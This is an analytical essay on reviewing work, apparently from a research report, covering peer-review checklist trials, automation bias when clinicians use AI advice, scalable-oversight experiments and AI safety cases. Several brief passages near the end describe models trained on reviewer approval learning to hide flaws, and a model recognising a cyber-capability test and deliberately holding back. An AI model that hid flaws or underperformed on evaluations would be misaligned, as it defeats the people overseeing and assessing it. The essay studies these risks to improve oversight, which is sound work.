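Medical journals have tried giving peer reviewers *reporting guidelines*, which list the information a paper should contain. CONSORT, a guideline for randomised trials, covers, for example, how the researchers assigned people to groups and what harms occurred. Reviewers can use these lists to decide where to look and to learn some of what a good report contains.

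An analysis can be well reported and still contain errors. If a guideline required the share analysis to name its source of prices, the AI agent could meet it by naming the source correctly, even if it counted the stock split as a loss. An item on whether the agent had adjusted the prices for splits would be more useful, because a missing answer would give the reviewer a reason to check.

Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, tested expertise and a checklist in the same trial. They randomly assigned papers submitted to a Spanish medical journal, *Medicina Clínica*, to receive an extra review by a statistician, a reporting guideline for the usual reviewers, both or neither. Two assessors then scored how much each of 115 papers had improved, on a scale from 36 to 180. The statistician's review raised scores by 5.5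 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). The guideline raised them by 0.9 points (−0.3 to 2.1), which could be due to chance.

The statistician's knowledge may not fully explain this result, because the statistician was also an extra reader with a narrower job. The usual reviewers received the guideline with a letter inviting them to use it, and nobody checked whether they did.

Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, made the request more explicit. In one trial, seven journals emailed some reviewers a list of ten important CONSORT items that papers often report badly. The email asked them to check each item and request anything missing. A second trial did the same for trial protocols (plans for future trials), using the SPIRIT guideline.

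The reminders made little or no difference. Published trial reports covered 69.3% of the ten items adequately when reviewers had received the email, and 66.6% when they hadn't (difference 2.7 points, 95% confidence interval −2.6 to 8.0). For protocols, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6% (difference 0.5 points, −5.2 to 6.3). With 421 published papers, these trials are much larger than most of the medical ones and make a large benefit unlikely.

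The reviewers may still have noticed the gaps. A reminder improves a published paper only if the reviewer reads the reminder, finds the gap and asks for a correction, and the authors then make it. Speich and colleagues suggest that unpaid reviewers may have been too busy for another task, but also that authors may have ignored their requests. They cite a trial by Jones and colleagues that leaves the same question open. Jones and colleagues gave reviewers the main outcome registered in advance for the trial under review, to compare with the one in the paper. Published papers still didn't match their registrations any better.

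Reporting improved more when someone's main task was checking the list. Cobo, Cortés and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review*, randomly assigned papers at *Medicina Clínica* to receive an additional review based on reporting guidelines. EASE's summary of the trial, *Effect of using report guidelines during peer review on final manuscript quality* (2011), calls the improvement moderate and adds that authors struggled to meet high methodological standards so late in their research. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, had a CONSORT expert evaluate the reporting in 12 of 24 papers. Speich and colleagues describe the improvement in these two trials as strong and recommend that journals hire people to do this work.

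However, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, combined the team's two *Medicina Clínica* trials and concluded that checklists had no effect on the final paper. Its estimate was 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.22 to 0.61), which is compatible with either no benefit or a moderate one. The estimate also combines two different interventions, a guideline that busy reviewers could ignore and an extra review devoted to it.

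### Junior reviewers with one task

Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, measured what reviewers noticed, not what authors later changed. They recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a randomised trial. Each completed an online training module and then assessed one paper with COBPeer, a tool that splits eight parts of CONSORT into yes-or-no questions. Reviewers also used it to check whether the paper's main outcome matched the registered one. The tool therefore gave reviewers knowledge as well as directing their attention.

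The researchers compared these assessments with the reviews that journals had received for the same papers, from an average of 2.5 reviewers per paper. Two experienced researchers decided which of the nine parts were really inadequate in each paper.

| | Junior researchers with COBPeer | Usual reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate parts reported, out of 421 | 352 (84%) | 80 (19%) |
| False alarms, out of 650 adequate parts | 241 (37%) | 131 (20%) |

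The junior researchers caught 272 more problems than the usual reviewers and raised 110 more false alarms. They were better at telling inadequate parts from adequate ones, not just more willing to complain. Their d′, the signal detection measure of this ability, was about 1.3, while the usual reviewers' was close to zero. When the usual reviewers complained about one of these parts, they were right 38% of the time, about as often as if they had picked parts at random, since 39% of all the parts were inadequate.

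The study shows that people with little experience can find many problems that experts leave unmentioned, but not that novices with a checklist are better reviewers than experts. Nobody had asked the usual reviewers to judge these nine parts, so they may not have judged the parts they didn't mention. The junior researchers had only this task, knew that they were in a study and had just been trained. They were also not randomly assigned. The study can't separate the effects of the tool, the training and the single task.

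The rate of false alarms varied widely between checklist items. Junior researchers caught 89% of the papers with inadequate information about registration and wrongly objected to only 5% of the others. For information about harms, they caught 97% of the inadequate papers but also objected to 92% of the adequate ones, so an objection was very weak evidence of a problem. A reader can quickly check for a registration number but needs judgment to decide whether a paper includes enough information about harms.

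Comparing a paper's main outcome with the registered one comes closest to looking for an actual error, because researchers who change their main outcome after seeing the results can pick one that looks favourable. Junior researchers caught 61% of these changes, with a false-alarm rate of 23%, while the usual reviewers caught 11%, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. To answer the question, the junior researchers had to look outside the paper, at the registration, for the evidence.

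### What human and AI reviewers notice

Experts may leave something unchecked even when they know how to check it. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from AI agents based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The agents had the journal's general criteria but no checklist of known flaws, and each could make at most five criticisms.

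The scientists judged 92% of the criticisms by each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, compared with 82% to 86% for the AI reviewers and 79% for the worst human reviewer. The AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more often important than the best human reviewer's. But the researchers hadn't planted any errors, so these figures don't measure how many flaws each reviewer missed.

The scientists' comments most often praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and methods. They also praised them for opening the code, which authors had supplied with 74% of the papers. In one case, an AI reviewer used the code to show that a paper's description of its central method was ambiguous. The scientist assessing that criticism was impressed and admitted to not regularly reading code because it would take too much time. This scientist lacked time, rather than awareness of bias or programming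 skill. A checklist item saying "open the code" might help, but only if the reviewer also had time to do it.

The AI reviewers' most common weakness was not knowing a field's norms. One complained that a particle physics paper didn't provide enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist replied that CERN keeps this information internally and doesn't expect authors to publish it. AI reviewers also claimed that information was missing when it was in the paper. One said that the researchers behind an air pollution paper had ignored a bias, when the paper included a procedure for correcting it.

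Human reviewers of the same paper mostly criticized different things. About 26% of one reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review, and for more than half of the criticisms, the second reviewer had said nothing about that part of the paper. Selective attention could explain this, but so could differences in expertise, since editors often choose reviewers who know about different aspects of a paper. Reviewers may also notice a problem and decide that it isn't worth mentioning.

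Together, the three AI reviewers commented on the parts of the paper behind 83% of the human criticisms, but they made the same criticism in only 46% of cases. They often reported a different problem from the one a human expert had found in the same place, though the limit of five criticisms each may explain some of the gap.

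## People checking AI answers

People may accept a wrong answer from an AI because they trust the AI too readily or because they know too little to see the error. Experiments have found evidence of both problems, though many can't separate the two.

### Doctors with faulty advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations offered to a random half of the physicians. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI that taught them to evaluate its output critically.

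*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The second group received faulty advice on only half of its cases, so if it did as well as the first group on the other half, it scored about 28 points lower on the cases with faulty advice.

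The paper attributes this loss to automation bias, but some of it probably has another cause. The comparison group got correct advice from ChatGPT on the same cases, and no group worked without it. A physician who didn't know the answer would score higher with correct advice than with wrong advice, even if they didn't trust ChatGPT too much. Still, the trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to bad advice.

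Radiologists with many years of practice are more likely to have the relevant knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

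| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience protected the radiologists to some extent, much as knowledge of the relevant diseases protected Mamede's residents. But even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. They probably could have rated more correctly without the suggestion, which would make this fairly strong evidence that experts defer too much. A smaller simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that more senior radiology residents were much less prone to automation bias. It included only 20 residents and calls for larger studies to confirm the result.

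In one recent trial, showing physicians information about an AI's accuracy reduced the effect of its faulty advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light signal. The rating averaged the judgments of three different language models. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not.

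The researchers call this a behavioural nudge, but the traffic light also showed physicians which answers to doubt, whereas a question such as "Am I trusting the machine too much?" applies equally to every case. The light's usefulness depends on the three models making different errors from ChatGPT. If all four make the same error, the light is green and the physician has more reason to accept the error.

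### Can reviewers beat simple deference?

Researchers in *scalable oversight* look for ways people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Bowman's team thought that cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one. People did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

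A person who answers the questions they know and trusts the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without checking any answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and the model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on those they don't. Together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%. But if a later model knows everything the person knows, the person no longer improves the score.

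The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, since harder questions may have led to longer conversations. The pattern was also absent from a second task, which used long stories that participants had no time to read in full. Participants could seldom know the answers themselves in that task, so the strategy would have been of little use.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own on questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants knew it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

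| Experiment | Basic version | With extra help | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 people question GPT-3.5 | 69% right | 73% (arguments for both answers) | 75% |
| 106 people research GPT-4's answers online | 74% right | 73% (suggested research questions) | 75% |

Neither kind of help made a significant difference to overall accuracy, and no group did better than someone who accepted every answer. In the second experiment, each person spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions, or about 16 hours in total, and the results were slightly worse than accepting every answer.

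It is easy to see why deference is hard to beat. Let *e* be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong answers that a reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of right answers that they reject by mistake. On questions with two possible answers, the reviewer does better than accepting everything only if

*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

When a quarter of the answers are wrong, a reviewer does better than someone who never objects only if their false-alarm rate is less than a third of their detection rate. The experts in *EduPanel* would meet that condition, since their detection rate was a little over four times their false-alarm rate. When 5% of the answers are wrong, the false-alarm rate must be less than a nineteenth of the detection rate, and those experts would do worse than someone who never objected. Newer models are probably right more often on questions like these,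 so reviewers now face a harder standard.

Deference is still not a sensible way to supervise AI, because someone who accepts every answer will never discover that a model has become unreliable. An occasional error can also do far more harm than many needless objections, which a simple count of right answers doesn't reflect.

### Two possible remedies

The arguments for both answers were meant to counter confirmation bias, so they are the closest thing to a debiasing prompt in these experiments. They also gave people factual claims about the subject, some possibly wrong. A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), gives the details.

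After talking to the model, people who hadn't seen the arguments raised the odds they gave to its answer about fivefold, compared with about threefold for people who had seen them. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments also made people more accurate on questions the model got wrong. But people also hesitated on questions the model got right, which cancelled much of the benefit. Overall, their stated probabilities were less accurate with the arguments than without them, with an average squared error (the Brier score) of 0.376 compared with 0.329.

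Some participants found errors by questioning the model. They gave the right answer in 72 conversations where the model had been wrong when the researchers asked it directly. In 20 of these, the model gave the participant the right answer. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, or questioned it in different ways and worked out the answer from its replies.

The suggested research questions in the second experiment resemble a content checklist. For each of its answers, GPT-4 wrote six questions meant to direct people to information that would show whether the answer was right. For the 12 wrong answers, subject experts judged only 39% of the questions likely to help a non-expert find the right answer. Even among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was only 55%.

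For every wrong answer, the list included at least one useful question. But a person with 20 minutes could easily spend them on the other questions, and following up a useful one took time and some knowledge of law or surgery. The medical students in Berlin, by contrast, had a list that contained the answer itself. People with the research questions were no more sceptical than the others when GPT-4 was wrong, and their confidence in its answer rose by less when it was right.

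After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Some said they took the answer to be correct because they had found nothing to contradict it.

Finding nothing is some evidence that an answer is right, but these participants gave it too much weight. Suppose a reviewer starts out 75% confident, and a search exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. If the search finds nothing, the reviewer's confidence should rise to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 81%. But it should fall to about zero for the 30% of wrong answers that the search exposes. Average confidence across all the wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 57%, but in the experiment it rose.

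Recchia and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, and they may be right, but ignorance could have had the same effect. Someone who knows little about evidence law may not realise how unlikely they are to find the relevant exception in 20 minutes, and so may put too much weight on not finding it. In that case, it might help to include a checklist item describing what a reviewer should expect to find if the answer were wrong.

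### The effort of objecting

People sometimes accept a wrong answer because objecting takes more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 people recruited online. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that the researchers had chosen but presented as extracted by an AI, and the person had to say whether it was correct. The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

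Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged an error. They flagged fewer figures than the other half and accepted more wrong ones, but they also raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), though this difference disappeared in the researchers' fuller analysis. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to object without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. Some may also have discovered, while looking for the correct figure, that the original was right.

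A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants, on top of a £1.95 payment, made no meaningful difference, but a larger one might have worked. It also didn't matter whether the AI had been right or wrong on the first three tables, which suggests that people weren't just relying on a first impression of its reliability.

The published version of *Bias in the Loop* reports that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. People who had been more sceptical of AI and automation in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also objected to more correct figures. The researchers did not assign attitudes at random, and fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey.

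The benefit of scepticism also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose greater scepticism raises both a person's detection rate and their false-alarm rate by six percentage points. In this experiment, where four in seven figures were wrong, accuracy would rise by 6 × (4/7 − 3/7), or about 0.9 points. If one in twenty were wrong, accuracy would fall by 6 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 5.4 points. The experiment therefore doesn't show that sceptics are better at reviewing an AI that is usually right.

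People corrected fewer errors when spotting them required knowledge of the subject. They corrected 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a valid figure. On one table, the AI's figure was right, but only 21% of people accepted it. Recognising that it was right required knowing about two ways of measuring emissions from purchased electricity.

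These percentages are rough because they come from very few tables. But a general tendency to trust the AI can't easily explain why people caught four in five of some errors and fewer than one in three of others, or why they trusted it too little in the last example.

The short list of rules at the bottom of every screen worked much like a content checklist. For instance, a valid figure had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount, not a percentage. Everyone had the list, so the experiment can't show how much it helped, but many people didn't apply the relevant rule even with it in front of them. Some of Braz's code reviewers had similar trouble with the MD5 flaw.

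If people avoid thinking through AI advice partly because it takes effort, a system could make that thinking harder to avoid. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this approach, called cognitive forcing, with people who received advice from an AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) cites their work as evidence that requiring people to make an initial decision before seeing the AI's advice can reduce overreliance.

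Both of Recchia's experiments included this step. Participants had to state how likely they thought each answer was before they saw the model's answer, and they still did no better than the model. Every group took this step, so the experiments don't show whether it helped, but it clearly wasn't enough. An initial decision gives people something to compare with the AI's answer, but people who are close to guessing, as Recchia's participants were, have little reason to prefer their own.

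### Evidence without a verdict

Giving people facts and letting them reach their own verdict has worked better. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. The team had also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level.

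On all 1,918 sentences, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. The researchers therefore let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and used the majority verdict of several people for each of the rest. Accuracy for the whole set rose to 89.3%.

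They then tested whether the AI could help people with those difficult sentences, even though it was worse at judging them. Different groups saw different parts of its work. People without help were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw the search results and selected quotations were right 73.3%. No other form of help significantly improved accuracy.

This is because the effect of the help depended on whether the AI's own verdict on a sentence was right. When it was right, search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, people did about as well with this help (64.0%) as without it (61.5%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than those without help.

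People deferred too much to the verdict, even though every group that saw one also read that it could be wrong. Removing the verdict reduced the problem. The successful version gave people knowledge specific to the sentence, which a fixed checklist can't do.

Showing people two opposing AI outputs, one for each verdict, also avoided overreliance. But it did not improve accuracy, perhaps because participants ignored so much text. The result was similar when Recchia's participants read arguments for both answers.

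When the team repeated the evidence version with more people, the combined accuracy of people and AI on all the sentences reached 91.3%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. They also chose the cut-off for the AI's confidence using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which may have inflated the measured accuracy.

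In a later round, people without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% in the first round. Search results and quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the version that included the AI's verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Some of the gain could have come from weaker participants dropping out rather than from practice. The results also suggest that help designed for beginners can become useless or harmful as they improve.

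Radiologists may respond to an AI's reasoning differently from Jain's participants. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases with advice from a language model. They improved most when the model explained its reasoning step by step, and were more likely to follow wrong advice when it listed possible diagnoses. Perhaps radiologists can compare each step with the scan, whereas Jain's participants had less knowledge to check the reasoning against and saw mainly sentences that were difficult for the AI.

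Critiques written by a model can also give reviewers knowledge they lack. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study of CriticGPT, a model that finds faults in other models' output. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A reviewer who can't tell a good critique from a bad one still lacks the knowledge needed to check the output.

None of these experiments compared a debiasing checklist with a content checklist on AI outputs. Recchia and colleagues note that there has been little empirical work on cognitive biases in scalable oversight. The evidence is indirect and comes from studies with different participants and tasks. It suggests that specific facts help more than a prompt to consider both sides, but only when people can find the useful facts and know how to use them.

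### Errors that survive review

In most of these experiments, the researchers either planted the errors or used a model's ordinary mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that an AI system trained on its reviewers' approval learns to avoid only the mistakes that reviewers notice, so its errors could be harder to find.

Structured review should matter most for tasks where people can't reliably tell whether an answer is right, such as deciding what an experiment implies about how a future model will behave. It matters less where a test can measure success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports progress by AI systems on ten problems of this second kind, but says the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

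The argument has an awkward consequence for content checklists. Suppose that a model's work contains 100 flaws and that a checklist names 80 of them, so its coverage is 80%. Reviewers catch 75% of the flaws on the list and 40% of the others. After each round of review, training removes the flaws that they caught and adds no new ones. These numbers are invented, but they show what happens:

| Rounds of training | Listed flaws left | Unlisted flaws left | Coverage |
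|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 63% |
| 2 | 5 | 7.2 | 41% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 22% |

The checklist's coverage falls from 80% to 22%, even though nobody has changed the list. That is below the level, about 31%, at which adding a list to a general prompt began to help the Berlin students. The checklist helped reduce the total number of flaws from 100 to fewer than 6, so the low figure doesn't mean that it has failed. The danger is that reviewers will keep trusting it as much as before.

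The outcome would be worse if training taught the model to hide flaws instead of avoiding them. Hidden flaws might still belong to categories on the checklist, which would keep its coverage high, but reviewers who looked for them would find fewer and fewer.

AI systems may also make mistakes that a checklist based on human errors doesn't cover. Bowkis and colleagues point out that language models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues. If an AI agent writes a safety test, the model taking it might identify it as a test from its style. A human reviewer would have no reason to look for such clues, and might not be able to see them even if they were on a checklist.

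If half of an AI's flaws were unlike human errors, a checklist that covered 80% of the human-like flaws and none of the others would cover 40% of the total. Nobody knows the real proportion. Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than a measurement, and they accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Beck's team modelled its planted errors on mistakes that language models had made in the same task, and most of these would look familiar to anyone who has checked a spreadsheet. A checklist based on AI systems' past mistakes should therefore cover more flaws than one taken from a textbook on human error, at least until the systems change.

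A debiasing checklist doesn't go out of date in this way, because it doesn't name any flaws. But if a model learns from the approval of reviewers who have asked themselves whether they are biased, the errors that remain will still be the ones those questions didn't help them find.

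## Reviewing safety cases

With enough effort, a person can find out whether an AI system's answer is right. A safety case is harder to check because its conclusion can be false even when every fact in it is true. Engineers in safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Their explanations for bad safety cases include both bias and missing knowledge, as do explanations for wrong diagnoses.

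### A safety case with four flaws

Suppose a developer wants to release a model and must first show that it wouldn't help criminals break into company networks. The *claim* at the top of the safety case is that the model can't do this. The *evidence* is a test in which the model tried 200 times to break into a practice network and failed every time. The *argument*, which connects the evidence to the claim, is that a model that always fails in the test would also fail against a real company. The *assumptions* are whatever else has to be true for the argument to work, and the people who wrote the case may not have noticed all of them.

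In an *inability argument*, a developer argues that its model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model has the ability, the developer has to argue instead that safeguards keep the model under control or that it can be trusted. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a published template by Goemans and colleagues for inability arguments about cyberattacks. The template's top claim, that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, is divided into two narrower claims, that the system wouldn't make attackers better at conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. These are divided again until each claim is small enough for evidence to support it directly.

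In the invented case, the evidence is strong as far as it goes. If the attempts were independent, a model with a success rate above 1.5% would fail 200 times in a row less than 5% of the time. But this applies only to that test under those conditions, and the case has four flaws:

- The testers made little effort to draw out the model's ability. They used one short prompt and basic tools, whereas an attacker would try many prompts, add better tools and perhaps train the model further.
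- The test was harder and narrower than the real task. The model had to complete a whole break-in alone, against one well-defended network. A criminal could do most of the work and ask for help with one step, or choose a company with poor defences.
- The model may have recognised the test, perhaps because one of the computers had the name "target-01", and held back.
- The developer plans to give the model better tools three months after release. The case assumes that the model will stay as it was during the test, but nobody wrote this down.

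An easier test would not have been a flaw, because failing an easy test is better evidence of inability than failing a hard one. A model that can't break into a badly defended network is even less likely to break into a well-defended one.

### Expecting the system to be safe

According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Nancy Leveson is probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. She is a safety engineer at MIT whose papers include *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). One of her objections is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is.

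Reviewers could in principle correct this, but a post that appears to be Leveson's argues that they suffer from the same bias as the writers. The post is in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on an engineers' mailing list. It recommends prescriptive regulation, meaning rules about what a safe system must have, based on historical precedent. Such rules work much like a content checklist, since an inspector uses them to look for features whose absence has caused harm before. The post also objects that regulators would need an impractical amount of expertise to judge each argument on its merits. So although it treats bias as the main problem, it also raises the problem of what reviewers know, and the rules it recommends would give them some of that knowledge.

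Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, was sceptical in the same discussion. He asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, it doesn't badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the US regulator's behalf. His question is fair, but those engineers work under detailed rules, so a good record might support the case for prescriptive regulation.

The best-known bad safety case was for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before, after nearly four years of work and at a cost of more than £400,000. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that the safety case had missed the key dangers. According to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books,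 the inquiry's main explanation was that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

That is confirmation bias, or something close to it. But other findings from the inquiry suggest different causes. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers by the inquiry's author, repeats that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft had any part in writing the safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed. The writers therefore lacked the knowledge of the people who knew the aircraft best. Haddon-Cave also complained that audits of military safety cases tended to examine the process and not the substance, and that officials signed off the Nimrod case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Reviewers like these may have been neither biased nor ignorant, and may simply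 not have examined the case itself.

The most useful finding for anyone designing a checklist is that 40% of the risks in the case were not properly closed off or mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. If that risk was already on the list, a longer list wouldn't have helped, and somebody needed to refuse to sign until every item had an answer.

Haddon-Cave already knew about the crash when he found bias, which is a reason for caution about that finding. In Zwaan's experiment, hindsight led physicians to see more bias. An assumption of safety looks worse after a crash, even though thousands of similar assumptions never lead to one. The count of unresolved risks is less open to this objection, because a reviewer could have counted them before the accident.

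His recommendations address several causes. He wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that people would think about managing risk and stop assuming safety. This debiasing measure is probably weak. He also wanted crews and maintenance staff to have a major role in writing the cases, which would supply knowledge, and the documents to be short enough for people to use.

### A list of bad arguments

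Reviewers may know a great deal about aircraft or software but have no training in logic. To help them, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, lists common reasoning errors. Two of the researchers independently read three published safety cases to see which errors occur in practice. The cases covered flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe, burying radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and managing European airspace as a whole. The third was preliminary.

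| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The two reviewers agreed on little. In the vertical separation case, all four shared findings were of one type, evidence that doesn't bear on the claim it is meant to support. Most findings of that type came from a single inference that the argument repeated, and Reviewer A had stopped marking the repeats. Apart from these, the reviewers found 13 fallacies and had none in common. Each reviewer pointed out two examples of ambiguous or misleading language, but they chose different examples.

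The reviewers knew something about fallacies and were looking for them, so a lack of instructions to look can't be the only reason they missed so many. Reviewer A had more training in logic and found a greater variety of fallacies, which fits the explanation that reviewers miss fallacies because they know too little about them, but two people are far too few to establish that. It's also uncertain how many of the findings were real flaws. The reviewers decided this by discussion, and concluded that one of the three "fallacies" in the waste case was sound reasoning.

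Greenwell and colleagues then combined five general lists of fallacies, dropped those that seemed unlikely to appear in safety arguments, and ended up with 33 in eight groups. One is *arguing from ignorance*, which means treating a lack of evidence against a claim as proof of it. They add that this is not a fallacy when somebody has searched thoroughly for such evidence. In the invented case, "We have seen no sign that the model can break into a network" is a good argument if testers seriously tried to make it do so, but not if they only gave it a single short prompt.

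Another is *oversimplification*, where evidence comes from a model of the system and nobody shows that the model matches the system itself, as with the practice network. But no item on the list covers a system that behaves differently because it has recognised a test. A reviewer might classify this as an unrepresentative sample, but only if they already knew that AI systems can do it.

The list leaves out wishful thinking because nobody is likely to write it openly into a safety case. That is probably true, but people who blame bias would say that wishful thinking affects which evidence the writers choose and how hard they look for problems. Reviewers can still use a list of fallacies to catch some of the resulting errors, even if the list doesn't include wishful thinking.

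Other lists go into more detail about a particular technology. For example, UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, has extensive prompts about what a safety case should cover. These prompts are content items, like Ely's lists of diagnoses.

Nobody seems to have shown that any of these lists makes reviewers more accurate. Greenwell and colleagues planned trials in which students and engineers would judge whether safety arguments were fallacious, some with the taxonomy and some without. They do not appear to have published the results, and there appears to be no other controlled study of people reviewing safety arguments. There are therefore no detection or false-alarm rates to compare with those from medicine or code review.

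The gap extends well beyond checklists. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* says there has been very little research on whether, how or why safety case methods as a whole work. Graydon and Holloway, in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found that people who propose ways to calculate confidence in a safety case usually illustrate them with an example rather than test them experimentally. Claims that bias affects the writing of safety cases are easier to find than measurements of its effect on reviewers. Hobbs (2015), for example, says in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult or impossible for writers to produce a case free of confirmation bias.

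### Defeaters

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) makes the systematic search for defeaters a central part of its method. Barrett and colleagues, who applied the method to the cyberattack template, distinguish three kinds of defeater.

A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that a claim is false. In the invented case, an outside tester might have got the model to break into a network. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, for instance that the practice network was offline during half of the attempts. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. The four planted flaws are mainly undercutting defeaters, because the model did fail 200 times, but that doesn't show it would fail if a criminal used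 it.

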